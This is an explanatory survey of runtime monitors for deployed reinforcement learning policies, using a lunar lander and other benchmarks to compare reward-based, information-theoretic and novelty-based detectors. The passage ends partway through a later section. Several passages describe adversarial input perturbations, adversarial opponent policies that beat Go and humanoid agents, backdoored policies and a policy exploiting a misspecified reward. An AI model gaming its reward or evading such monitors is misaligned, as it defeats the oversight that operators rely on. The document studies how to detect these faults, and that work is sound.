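# Runtime detection of adversarial or degraded reinforcement learning policies

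## What can go wrong with a deployed policy, and how a detector works

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a sequence of decisions. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns over many attempts to maximize the total reward. Training produces a policy, the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. In many applications, people then check the policy, freeze its parameters and deploy it. A runtime detector is a second program that monitors the deployed policy and raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

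*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues for runtime monitors on the grounds that a robot outside controlled conditions will inevitably meet situations in which its learned policy becomes unreliable. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2021) point out that training may take millions of episodes, but a detector often has to spot a change within tens of episodes, and a critical failure within less than one.

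### The loop, with a lunar lander in it

*Lunar Lander*, from Gymnasium, a public library of practice environments, is a good example. It simulates a small spacecraft that has to come down on a landing pad. At every step the agent receives eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt, rate of rotation, and a 0 or 1 for each leg to show whether it is touching the ground. The agent then picks one of four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. The simulator works out where the lander goes next and gives a reward. Approaching the pad, slowing down and staying upright all raise the reward. Firing the main engine subtracts 0.3 points per frame, and firing a side engine subtracts 0.03. The last step adds 100 points if the lander comes to rest and subtracts 100 if it crashes.

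One such flight is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. A return of 200 counts as a solution. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) trains a policy with an average return of about 230, then introduces nine kinds of disruption to test which detectors catch them.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the state (what is true of the lander) from the observation (what the agent receives). The two are the same in the undisturbed simulator but differ when a sensor breaks.

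### Five kinds of fault

An observation fault corrupts the agent's observations but doesn't change the physics. For example, the lander is upright but its tilt sensor reads ten degrees, so the policy corrects a lean that doesn't exist. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues call this a "sensory anomaly" in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Mittag and colleagues simulate noise on all eight numbers in the observation, readings that drop to zero, and readings that arrive up to ten steps late. Real sensor errors also tend to persist. In an example from Nasvytis and colleagues, a smudge on a camera lens spoils a whole series of pictures in the same way.

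In a dynamics fault, the environment or the actuators respond differently to the same action, while the sensors still work correctly. Nasvytis and colleagues call this a "semantic anomaly". For example, Gymnasium's lander has settings for gravity, wind and turbulence, and a policy trained in still air has a dynamics fault when it flies in wind. A sticking engine is also a dynamics fault. Policies that move from a simulator to a real machine can meet this fault from their first step, because a simulation only imitates the world. Schott and colleagues describe the resulting loss of performance as the reality gap.

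A manipulated input resembles an observation fault, except that somebody chose the error. In the formulation that Schott and colleagues give for neural networks in general, the attacker starts from a true input $x$ and looks for an altered one, $x'$, that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart its two outputs are, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker allows. For the lander, $f$ is the policy and $x$ is the eight readings. The attacker changes the readings the policy reacts to most, while random noise of the same size can fall on any of the eight. An attacker who can see the parameters can compute a usable $x'$ with a single gradient step.

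The lander flies alone, so an example of an adversarial opponent has to come from a different game. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, used two simulated humanoid robots, a runner who must cross a line and a blocker who must prevent it. They trained a blocker by reinforcement learning against a frozen runner, without altering the runner's inputs or parameters. The blocker never learned to stand up, but it won 86% of episodes by lying on the ground in contorted positions, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning through its effect on what the runner observed. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used the same approach to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games.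 Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and none withstood newly trained adversaries.

The policy itself can also be bad. Someone may have overwritten its parameters, or a round of retraining may have made it worse. An attacker may have tampered with the training data, which *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats separately from attacks at run time. Such tampering can produce a backdoored policy, which behaves normally until a planted trigger appears. Or training may have gone well but used the wrong reward. In Gymnasium's lander, a leg earns ten points for touching the ground and loses ten if it lifts off again. If a designer forgot the penalty, the reward would encourage bouncing, and a policy that bounced would earn high returns.

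Gleave and colleagues note that validating a model and then freezing it is standard practice in safety-critical systems. Freezing also helps an attacker, because the policy stays fixed. Noisy sensors, wind, tampered readings and hostile opponents don't change a frozen policy's parameters, so a detector meant to catch bad policies is very often detecting bad conditions. The difference matters when choosing how to respond to an alarm. Greenberg and Mannor list the options as manual control, retraining, diagnosis or a halt. Reloading the approved parameters would repair a corrupted policy but would not fix a stuck engine.

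### The parts of a detector

A detector starts from reference data, which are episodes recorded under normal operation. Mittag and colleagues used 30 clean flights. Greenberg and Mannor used up to 10,000 episodes, though they found 300 enough for reasonable results with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Detectors of this type need no recorded failures. This is an advantage because, as Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) observe in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, producing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and there are too many kinds to collect. The weakness is that the detector treats whatever the reference data contain as normal, so one built from flights by the bouncing lander would treat bouncing as normal.

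The designer next chooses the signal, the part of the record that the detector reads. For each step, the record holds the observed state, the action, the reward and the next state, and a designer with access to the network can add its internal activations. The choice of signal limits which faults the detector can catch. A detector that reads only rewards will miss a drifting sensor until the drift lowers the rewards.

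From the signal the detector computes an anomaly score at each step or episode, higher meaning less normal. One of the simplest in Mittag and colleagues' collection is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$z_t = (x_t - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x_t - \mu)$$

where $x_t$ is the signal at step $t$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are its mean and covariance in the reference data. For a single number this is the squared count of standard deviations from the mean: if tilt normally averages zero with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, a tilt of 15 degrees scores 9. With several numbers the covariance brings in how they usually move together. A moderate tilt may be ordinary while the lander is rotating back upright and quite strange while it is rotating further over.

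The threshold, which turns scores into decisions, also usually comes from normal data. Most of the detectors in the lander benchmark set it at a high percentile of the normal scores. Nasvytis and colleagues set theirs so that about 1% of normal episodes would raise an alarm.

The last part of the detector is the alarm. A one-step detector raises it as soon as a single transition scores above the threshold, while others, such as CUSUM, first add up small deviations over time. The people in charge decide whether the system then switches to a safe fallback controller, hands control to a human operator, or stops.

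### Why methods for images do not simply carry over

Much of the earlier work on out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising unfamiliar inputs, dealt with image classifiers, whose answers have no influence on the next picture they receive. Mittag and colleagues stress that a policy, in contrast, helps to generate its own future inputs. For example, firing the left engine changes every later reading.

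In their stuck-engine test, the records given to the detectors held the action that the policy commanded, not the one the engine carried out. The best detector, which estimates how common a state is in the reference data, still reached an AUROC of 0.919 (defined below; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The stuck engine had carried the lander to places where it does not normally go. Detecting such unusual states is useful for raising an alarm but not much use for finding the broken part.

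Rewards at different steps of an episode are also correlated. Greenberg and Mannor measured the rewards of a fixed HalfCheetah agent over 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, and found correlations that last for hundreds of steps and vary over the course of the episode. Many standard statistical tests assume independent samples, so they would treat a hundred slightly low rewards in a row as a hundred separate pieces of evidence, even though a single stumble may have caused them all.

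A policy reacts to what it observes, so it can compensate for a fault, which has no real counterpart in classification. For example, if the lander drifts in a side wind and the policy fires the side engines for a hundred extra frames, the return drops by 3 points out of roughly 230. The landing and the return both look normal, and the fault shows up mainly as a change in which actions the policy takes. Compensation can therefore make a larger fault look small, and small faults are harder to detect.

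### Unusual is not the same as harmful

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) hold that a detector should respond only to changes that raise the policy's expected cost. If a drone's policy is unaffected by colour and lighting, for example, more obstacles should set off the alarm but new wallpaper should not. In their simulations, two standard detectors did about as well as theirs on harmful changes, but also flagged harmless ones.

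The experiments by Gleave and colleagues give good evidence that unfamiliar behaviour alone often does no harm. Most of the victim policies lost to adversaries trained against them but coped with opponents that moved at random or not at all, which they had never met in training. These untrained opponents won less than 1% of the time in the sumo and line-crossing games, though they won 30 to 50% of the time in a penalty shootout.

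A fault can also pass through readings that look perfectly ordinary. A delayed observation is a normal observation, only late. On the lander, the best of eight detectors managed an AUROC of just 0.697 against delays. (The researchers applied the delay to recorded flights, so the policy never had to fly with it, and the test says nothing about how much harm it would do.)

A detector that watches for harm can respond too late, because harm takes time to show. The method of Farid and colleagues needs to measure how poorly the robot performed over completed episodes. Their robot arm, trained to grasp mugs, had to attempt three or four bowls before the detector declared a shift. That is quick for a warehouse but too slow for a drone heading for a wall. Römer and colleagues look for a middle way, though in robots that learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. Such policies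 can often handle brief, mild novelty, but several unfamiliar observations in a row tend to cause compounding errors. Their detector therefore predicts failure only when recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are also unusually uncertain. This assumes that a policy that can't handle its situation will usually show both signs.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector assigns one score to each of ten episodes. The five normal episodes score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The five faulty ones score 3.5, 4.5, 6, 7 and 8.

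AUROC is the probability that a random faulty case scores higher than a random normal one. Five faulty and five normal episodes make 25 pairs. The faulty episode at 3.5 scores higher than three normal ones, the one at 4.5 scores higher than four, and the remaining three score higher than all five, which makes 3 + 4 + 15 = 22 pairs. The AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. Computing AUROC requires no threshold, which is part of its appeal but also means, as Nasvytis and colleagues note, that it does not provide a rule for deciding when to raise an alarm.

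A working detector needs a threshold, and other measures apply once it is set. The true-positive rate is the share of faulty cases that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that do. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and true-positive rate $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, and is high only when both are.

| Threshold | Faulty episodes caught | False alarms | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
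|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3.2 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The lower threshold has the higher F1 score, but an operator who has to ground the lander at every alarm may well prefer the higher one. The precision of 0.71 also depends on half the episodes being faulty. If one episode in a hundred were faulty, the same threshold would give about 40 false alarms for every true one, and precision would fall to roughly 2.5%, even though the true-positive and false-positive rates would not change. Some studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. With only five faulty episodes, reaching 95% requires catching all five, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.40.

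The meaning of all these rates depends on whether they are measured per episode or per step. A false-positive rate of 1% per episode means an average of one false alarm in a hundred flights, while 1% per step means an average of five false alarms in a single flight of 500 steps.

Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of a fault and the first alarm after it. Mittag and colleagues started every fault at step 166 of a 500-step flight and recorded a miss as the full remaining 334 steps, so their average delays include both late alarms and missed faults. In their results, a detector with a high AUROC could still have a long delay. The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, compares each next state with the predictions of a learned dynamics model, and its average delay was 271.9 steps. The delay was long because the threshold was cautiously set at the highest score seen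 on held-out normal data. Many faulty steps scored higher than their normal counterparts but never reached that threshold. A detector based on rolling statistics of the signal had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.839, and an average delay of 49.2 steps. These figures come from one environment and one policy and depend on the design of the test, so the ranking may well not hold elsewhere.

A short delay can mislead too, since a detector that constantly raises alarms has a delay of zero. When Mittag and colleagues altered the lander's motion only on steps where the policy commanded the main engine, CUSUM had the shortest average delay, 145.9 steps, but its AUROC on that fault was 0.470, slightly worse than chance.

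## Detecting lost performance from rewards

The most direct way to check whether a policy still does its job is to monitor the rewards it collects. The rewards define the job, so a lasting fall in the average return is lost performance, whatever caused it. A detector that uses only rewards needs no model of the environment and no access to the policy's network.

Rewards are not always available, though. A simulator computes them from the true state at every step, but a real machine has to compute them from sensor readings, so a tilt sensor that is ten degrees off also adds error to the reward. Some rewards arrive late. The lander gains or loses its 100 points on the last step, when it is too late for an alarm to help. A reward can also measure the wrong thing, as with the bouncing lander, whose high returns are not evidence of good performance.

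### An episode as a single measurement

Even when good rewards are available, the obvious test, comparing the average reward over recent episodes with the average in the reference data, can be very weak because some steps are far noisier than others. In Pendulum, a practice environment where the agent has to keep a pole pointing upwards, Greenberg and Mannor found that the variance of the reward was up to 100,000 times as high at some steps as at others. In a plain average, noise from the high-variance steps hides changes in reward at the other steps.

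Greenberg and Mannor solve this by weighting the steps. They treat the $T$ rewards of an episode as one vector, $X = (X_1, \dots, X_T)$. Rewards within an episode may depend on each other in any way, but each episode must be an independent draw from the same distribution. From the reference episodes, the detector estimates the mean reward at each step, $\mu_0$, and the covariance matrix, $\Sigma_0$, which records how much each step's reward varies and how rewards at different steps vary together. A HalfCheetah episode has 1,000 steps, so its covariance matrix would have about half a million distinct entries. They therefore average the rewards over blocks of 25 steps, which leaves 40 blocks and 820 entries to estimate.

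The next step is to define deterioration. In uniform deterioration, the mean reward drops by the same amount $\epsilon$ at every step and the covariance doesn't change:

$$H_0: \; \mathbb{E}[X] = \mu_0 \qquad\qquad H_A: \; \mathbb{E}[X] = \mu_0 - \epsilon \mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. A classical result, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, states that the most powerful way to choose between two such hypotheses is to compare how probable the data are under each. If the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution, twice the logarithm of that ratio comes out as

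$$2\epsilon \, \mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (X - \mu_0) + \epsilon^2 \, \mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} \mathbf{1}$$

The second term is the same for all data. The first depends on the data only through the weighted sum

$$s = \mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} X$$

so the detector computes $s$ and raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold. (In the terms used so far, $-s$ is the anomaly score.) The weights don't contain $\epsilon$, so the designer doesn't have to guess the size of the drop in advance, as CUSUM requires. When the steps are uncorrelated, each weight is simply one divided by that step's variance. When they are correlated, the inverse covariance also takes account of how far one step's reward repeats what another's already showed.

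To evaluate several episodes together, the detector adds up their values of $s$. It can also check partway through an episode, using only the part of the mean and covariance that covers the steps so far, so a severe failure can raise an alarm before the first bad episode ends.

### An example with two steps

Suppose an episode has two steps with uncorrelated rewards. The first reward has variance 1 and the second has variance 100. A fault then lowers the mean reward at each step by 1.

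The plain sum drops by 2. Its variance is 1 + 100 = 101, so its standard deviation is about 10.05, and the drop is 2/10.05 = 0.20 standard deviations per episode.

The weighted sum uses weights of 1 and 1/100, so it drops by 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. Its variance is $1^2 \times 1 + 0.01^2 \times 100 = 1.01$, so its standard deviation is about 1.005. The drop is 1.0 standard deviations, five times as large as for the plain sum.

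Over $K$ episodes the shift grows by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, because the total drop grows in proportion to $K$ and the noise only in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$. If the operator wants a shift of three standard deviations before trusting an alarm, the plain sum needs 228 episodes and the weighted sum, computed from the same data, needs 9.

Greenberg and Mannor give a general formula for this gain. With $V_{\text{plain}}$ for the variance of one episode's plain sum and $V_{\text{weighted}}$ for the variance of its weighted sum, it is

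$$G^2 = \frac{V_{\text{plain}} \, V_{\text{weighted}}}{T^2}$$

For the two-step episode, it gives $101 \times 1.01 / 4 = 25.5$. It is never below 1, and with uncorrelated steps it equals 1 only when all the variances are equal, in which case the weighted and plain sums give the same test.

The weighted test is optimal, meaning that no other test with the same false-positive rate catches more cases, if the rewards are normally distributed with known mean and covariance, the episodes are independent, and the deterioration is uniform. Real rewards are rarely normal, and those in the test environments clearly weren't. Without assuming normality, Greenberg and Mannor prove the weaker result that, over a long enough run of episodes, the weighted sum detects a uniform drop at least as well as the plain sum.

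Uniformity is the condition that matters most in practice. In the two-step example, if the noisy step's mean falls by 10 while the quiet step's mean rises by 0.1, the agent loses 9.9 points per episode, nearly a full standard deviation of the plain sum. But the weighted sum changes by $0.1 - 0.01 \times 10 = 0$, so the weighted test, which was 25 times more efficient before, cannot detect the loss however many episodes it gets.

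For this reason Greenberg and Mannor also define partial deterioration, in which only a share $p$ of the steps gets worse and nobody knows which. The exact test would have to try every possible subset, of which there are 91,390 for 40 blocks and $p = 0.9$. Their approximation computes $\Sigma_0^{-1}(X - \mu_0)$ to get one number per block, then sums the lowest 36. Leaving out the four highest prevents a few blocks that happen to improve from hiding a decline elsewhere. For normally distributed rewards, the approximation is close to optimal when the drop is small, which is when a good test is most useful.

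### What the reward test caught

Greenberg and Mannor trained agents for Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, in which a simulated person has to walk without falling. They recorded reference episodes for each, then changed the tasks without retraining the agents. In Pendulum they altered the pole's length or mass, or added noise to the actions. In HalfCheetah they altered gravity or body mass, and in Humanoid the size of the legs. In all three they also raised the action cost, the part of the reward that penalises the use of force.

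They compared their uniform and partial tests with the plain mean, CUSUM, and Hotelling's test, a standard test for a change in any direction in a vector of means. A sixth, mixed test ran the partial test, the plain mean, and Hotelling's test together. They used a bootstrap that resamples whole reference episodes to set each of the six tests to a 5% chance of a false alarm per 50 episodes in HalfCheetah and per 30 in the other two environments. The actual rates on fresh normal episodes were close to 5%, so no test gained an advantage by raising more false alarms.

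The uniform, partial and mixed tests caught the higher action cost in all 100 runs in every environment, usually within a few episodes, and did the same for noisy actions in Pendulum. The plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test missed most of these cases. In Pendulum, the plain mean failed to detect even a tripled action cost. In some HalfCheetah scenarios, these three older tests did worse with ten full episodes than with the first 100 steps of one, because the later steps added more noise than evidence.

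Each test used both a short and a long window of past episodes, 5 and 50 in HalfCheetah. The short window quickly caught a 30% rise in action cost, but detecting a 10% rise required the long one.

The most impressive results come from raising the action cost, which is a rather favourable case. A frozen policy doesn't react to its rewards, so its behaviour stays exactly the same and only the rewards change. The extra penalty is also spread over the whole episode, which suits a test designed for uniform deterioration. Results were mixed for changes to the body or the physics, which are closer to a real fault. With a longer pole in Pendulum, some rewards fell while the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, as in the two-step example above, and the uniform test failed. The partial test worked despite a similar problem in HalfCheetah under stronger gravity, but not with Pendulum's extreme weights.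 Only the mixed test gave at least reasonable results in every scenario, and it was never far behind the best of its components. That makes it the safest choice of the six for someone who doesn't know what will go wrong.

With a shorter pole, the weighted tests raised an alarm even though the total reward went up. Greenberg and Mannor count this as an advantage, since the tests may detect a change before it does damage. An operator who wanted alerts only for lost performance would call it a false alarm.

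### Monitoring the interaction instead

A policy that compensates for a fault can keep its rewards up for a long time. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, therefore measure how closely observations, actions and outcomes depend on one another, without using rewards. They report that their monitor detected 89.3% of perturbations, while a reward-based monitor detected 44.0%.

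Their main measure, bipredictability, comes from information theory. The entropy $H$ of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits. The mutual information $MI$ of two variables is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. With $S$ for the observation, $A$ for the action and $S'$ for the next observation, bipredictability is

$$P = \frac{MI(S, A; S')}{H(S) + H(A) + H(S')}$$

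It can't exceed 0.5, because the mutual information is at most the smaller of $H(S')$ and $H(S) + H(A)$, and the smaller of two numbers is at most half their sum.

Two examples show how $P$ behaves. If the observation and action are independent coin flips (1 bit each) and the next observation records both (2 bits), the observation and action determine the outcome completely, so the mutual information is 2 bits and $P = 2/4 = 0.5$. If the action instead copies the observation, and the next observation is the same bit again, the outcome is still perfectly predictable, but $P = 1/3$ because the action adds 1 bit to the denominator without adding new information. Hafez and colleagues call this reduction the informational cost of agency. Their trained HalfCheetah agents averaged 0.33.

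They track three more quantities alongside $P$:

$$H_f = H(S' \mid S, A) \qquad H_b = H(S, A \mid S') \qquad \Delta H = H_f - H_b$$

$H_f$ is the uncertainty about the outcome once the observation and action are known, and $H_b$ is the uncertainty about the observation and action once the outcome is known. Trouble in the environment is meant to raise $H_f$ and trouble in the agent to raise $H_b$, which would help to locate a fault. The published detection rates pool all the kinds of fault, so they don't show whether this works. The paper also describes outcomes in normal operation as harder to predict than to trace back, but $\Delta H$ averaged −0.56, which by definition means the opposite.

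A more basic problem is that $\Delta H$ doesn't measure the coupling between outcomes and the observations and actions. If we write out its two conditional entropies, the mutual information cancels and leaves $\Delta H = H(S') - H(S, A)$, which only compares how varied the outcomes are with how varied the observations and actions are.

The experiment tested 21 HalfCheetah agents under each of eight small perturbations, in 168 trials. The perturbations were noise of 1% or 3% on the observations, noise of 1%, 3% or 4% on the actions, a push of 5 or 10 newtons on the torso, and gravity at 110%. Each trial ran for 50 episodes, with the perturbation starting at episode 15. The monitor sorted every observed number and action into three bins and computed the four quantities over 300-step windows that advanced 50 steps at a time. It counted a perturbation as detected if any of the four quantities,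 in any later window, moved more than three standard deviations from its average over the first 14 episodes. The comparison monitor applied the same rule to the average reward in each window.

| Signal | Perturbations detected | Median delay in windows |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four quantities | 89.3% | 42 |
| $P$ | 73.2% | 74 |
| $H_f$ | 70.8% | 69 |
| $H_b$ | 69.6% | 75 |
| $\Delta H$ | 69.0% | 67 |
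| Reward | 44.0% | 184 |

Hafez and colleagues didn't match the two monitors' false-alarm rates. They used a threshold of three standard deviations for every signal, but one monitor had four chances per window to cross it and the other had one. They also acknowledge that they ran no separate false-positive test on unperturbed data, so the study doesn't show how often either monitor would raise an alarm when nothing was wrong.

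A rough calculation suggests that false alarms could be common. The 36 episodes after the perturbation contain 120 non-overlapping windows. If the readings were independent and normally distributed, each would have a 0.27% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. A single signal would then raise a false alarm in about 28% of trials, and four independent signals would do so in about 73%. The four quantities are closely related, so the true rate for the combined monitor may well be lower, although the overlapping windows push it up. Luck could therefore account for part of both the 89.3% and the 44.0%.

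Comparing one signal with one is fairer, and gives 73.2% for $P$ against 44.0% for reward. The extra chances can't explain this large gap. But equal thresholds don't guarantee equal false-alarm rates, since the signals may have differently shaped distributions. The advantage also depended on how the agents learned. Hafez and colleagues trained 11 agents with the SAC algorithm and 10 with PPO. For the SAC agents, the perturbations moved the information measures by 0.93 to 1.02 standard deviations on average and the reward by 0.60. For the PPO agents, all the signals moved by about 0.5 standard deviations, and the monitor's advantage came from combining four of them, which is where the unmatched false-alarm rates matter most.

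$\Delta H$ alone did almost as well as $P$, even though it doesn't measure coupling. This suggests that much of what the monitor detected was a change in the spread of observations and actions, which simpler statistics might also catch.

A delay of 42 windows is about 2,100 steps, or two episodes, and a delay of 184 windows is about nine episodes. The reward monitor missed more than half of the trials, so its median delay covers only the ones it caught.

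The reward baseline was a plain windowed average, the kind of statistic that did badly in Greenberg and Mannor's HalfCheetah tests. Their weighted test might have scored well above 44.0%. Some of the misses may also have been correct, since a monitor of lost performance shouldn't raise an alarm if 1% sensor noise doesn't reduce the agent's return. The study makes a reasonable case that interaction statistics react to small faults sooner than average reward does, but it doesn't establish how much sooner at an equal rate of false alarms.

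A companion paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026), proposes that the monitor also respond to an alarm by damping the agent's actions or filtering its inputs. Hafez and colleagues haven't tested that part of the design.

### Predicting a violation during the episode

Some failures don't affect the rewards until they happen. In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced, and earns one point for every step the pole stays up. Suppose that running the cart off the end of its track counts as a safety violation. Until the violation, an episode heading for the end of the track earns exactly the same rewards as a safe one, so no weighting of past rewards can distinguish the two.

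*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) uses the rewards the agent expects instead of those it has received. It monitors agents trained by Q-learning. These agents estimate the total future reward they expect after taking each available action, called the action's Q-value, and pick the action with the highest one. The monitor reads these Q-values at every step and predicts whether the episode will end in a violation.

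The monitor first groups similar states. It divides each of a state's Q-values by a fixed bucket size $d$ and rounds up, then puts two states in the same group if all their rounded values match. With $d = 5$, a state with Q-values of −42, −38 and −41 is in the same group as one with −43, −36 and −44, because both become −8, −7 and −8. In Cart-Pole, this reduced 424,962 recorded states to 1,659 groups. The monitor then represents the episode so far as a list of ones and zeros that shows which groups it has visited, but not in what order.

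A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, estimates the probability of a violation from this list. The spread among the trees gives a confidence interval, and the monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%. Using the upper end gives earlier but less reliable alarms. In Cart-Pole, waiting for the lower end to pass 50% removed all the false alarms and delayed the average alarm from step 41 to step 57.

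Unlike the detectors described so far, this one learns from recorded failures. Zolfagharian and colleagues ran each trained agent from random starting points and labelled the episodes as safe or unsafe. They collected 2,200 Cart-Pole episodes, 215 of them unsafe, and 2,200 Mountain-Car episodes, 279 of them unsafe. In Mountain-Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and an episode is unsafe if the car crosses the left edge. They also collected 4,000 episodes of simulated highway driving, 222 of which ended in a collision, so gathering similar data on a real road would involve real crashes.

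They then tested each monitor on 1,000 new episodes from the same agent:

| Environment | Unsafe episodes | Caught | False alarms | Average step of alarm | Average steps left before violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 | 99 | 11 | 41 | 104 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 | 132 | 2 | 21 | 74 |
| Highway driving | 59 | 40 | 46 | 4 | 3 |

In the first two results, the monitor caught every violation with few false alarms, on average with more than 70% of the episode remaining.

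Highway driving is the hardest of the three tasks and the closest to a real application, and the monitor did much worse there. It missed about a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. Zolfagharian and colleagues report a precision of about 97% for this task, but that figure is an average weighted by the number of safe and unsafe episodes, so it mostly reflects the 941 safe ones. When they gave the monitor the number of visits to each group instead of only ones and zeros, its accuracy late in the episode improved, but false alarms rose to 67. The monitor also gave little warning, three steps on average and sometimes only one. In one episode, the car closes in on a slower one, the predicted risk starts to rise at step 12 and passes 50% at step 14, and the cars collide soon after. Whether that leaves enough time depends on how fast the fallback can brake.

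The monitor only works for agents that have Q-values and choose from a fixed list of actions. The bucket size needs tuning for each task. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose it by comparing performance in operation, which may slightly inflate the results.

More importantly for deployment, they tested the monitor on the same agents in the same unaltered environments that supplied its training data, so it learned to recognise the ways an imperfect policy already failed. They didn't test it with a worn actuator, a drifting sensor or altered parameters, and there is reason to doubt that it would do as well. The Q-values come from the agent's own network, so if a sensor is faulty, they may stay high until the agent crashes.

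A changed environment would probably also produce groups of Q-values that were absent from the random forest's training data. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the agent whenever that happened, but chose to ignore the unknown groups because they were rare in testing and the predictions remained accurate without them. Unknown groups might be common after a real fault, and ignoring them would then discard the clearest sign that something had changed.

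## Detecting unfamiliar observations and changed dynamics

A detector can also use novelty as its signal, which lets it react to faults that nobody anticipated, provided they make something in the record unusual. Which faults it can catch depends mostly on whether it checks single observations or transitions from one state and action to the next state. A detector that checks observations reacts when the lander is in a state it rarely reaches, while one that checks transitions reacts when the lander moves in a way it normally doesn't.

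### Distance from normal features

The Mahalanobis distance is most useful when several numbers normally move together. Suppose two features of an observation each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The squared distance of a point $(x_1, x_2)$ is then

$$D^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}$$

The point (1, 1) has a squared distance of 0.2/0.19 = 1.05, and the point (1, −1) has 3.8/0.19 = 20. In both points, each coordinate is one standard deviation from its mean, so a detector that checked the features separately would treat the two points alike. If the features follow a normal distribution, the chance that a point drawn from that distribution has a squared distance above $D^2$ is $e^{-D^2/2}$, which is 59% for (1, 1) and about 1 in 22,000 for (1, −1).

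Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the Mahalanobis distance to features taken from the policy's own network. Using features is nearly necessary for images, because an 84-by-84-pixel image has 7,056 values, and their covariance matrix has almost 25 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well. The covariance matrix for 50 features has 1,275 distinct entries.

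Features that lead to different actions tend to form separate clusters, so the method estimates a separate normal distribution for each action $a$:

$$D_a^2(s) = (\phi(s) - \mu_a)^\top \Sigma_a^{-1} (\phi(s) - \mu_a)$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the feature vector for observation $s$, and $\mu_a$ and $\Sigma_a$ are the mean and covariance of the features when the policy chose action $a$. The distance from $\phi(s)$ to the nearest cluster is a natural anomaly score.

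A robust version of the score handles reference data that contain some bad readings. If 99 readings have mean 0 and variance 1, adding a single bad reading of 50 moves the mean to 0.5 and the variance to about 25.7. A new reading of 10 then scores 3.5 instead of 100. Robust estimates of the mean and covariance avoid this by relying on the most tightly grouped part of the data.

Another version uses conformal inference to avoid assuming a Gaussian distribution. In the standard form, the designer sets aside some ordinary observations, say 99, and ranks their scores. A new ordinary observation is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so a threshold at the 95th lowest score gives a false-positive rate of at most 5% per observation. This holds if the new observation is interchangeable with the old ones, but successive steps of one flight resemble each other too closely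 to meet that condition.

Zhang and colleagues tested their detectors on classical control tasks, Atari games and simulated driving, using random, adversarial and out-of-distribution observations. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the work, covered only Atari and used frames from other environments as its out-of-distribution observations. This is a fairly easy test, because a frame from the wrong game differs from the expected input far more than a frame seen through a slightly dirty lens does.

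The method requires little extra computation. The policy already computes the features, and with 50 of them each distance takes about 2,500 multiplications per action. The designer needs access to the activations, and clustering by action requires a fixed list of actions.

Its main weakness is that the features of two very different observations can be nearly the same, because training a network to choose actions doesn't preserve details that make no difference to the choice. Distance in feature space is then a poor measure of how much the observations differ. The score also depends on one observation at a time, so a familiar observation at the wrong moment scores as normal.

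### Nearest neighbours and random targets

The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that each cluster is roughly an ellipse. If a robot arm passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the mean of its positions is inside the obstacle, where the score is lowest.

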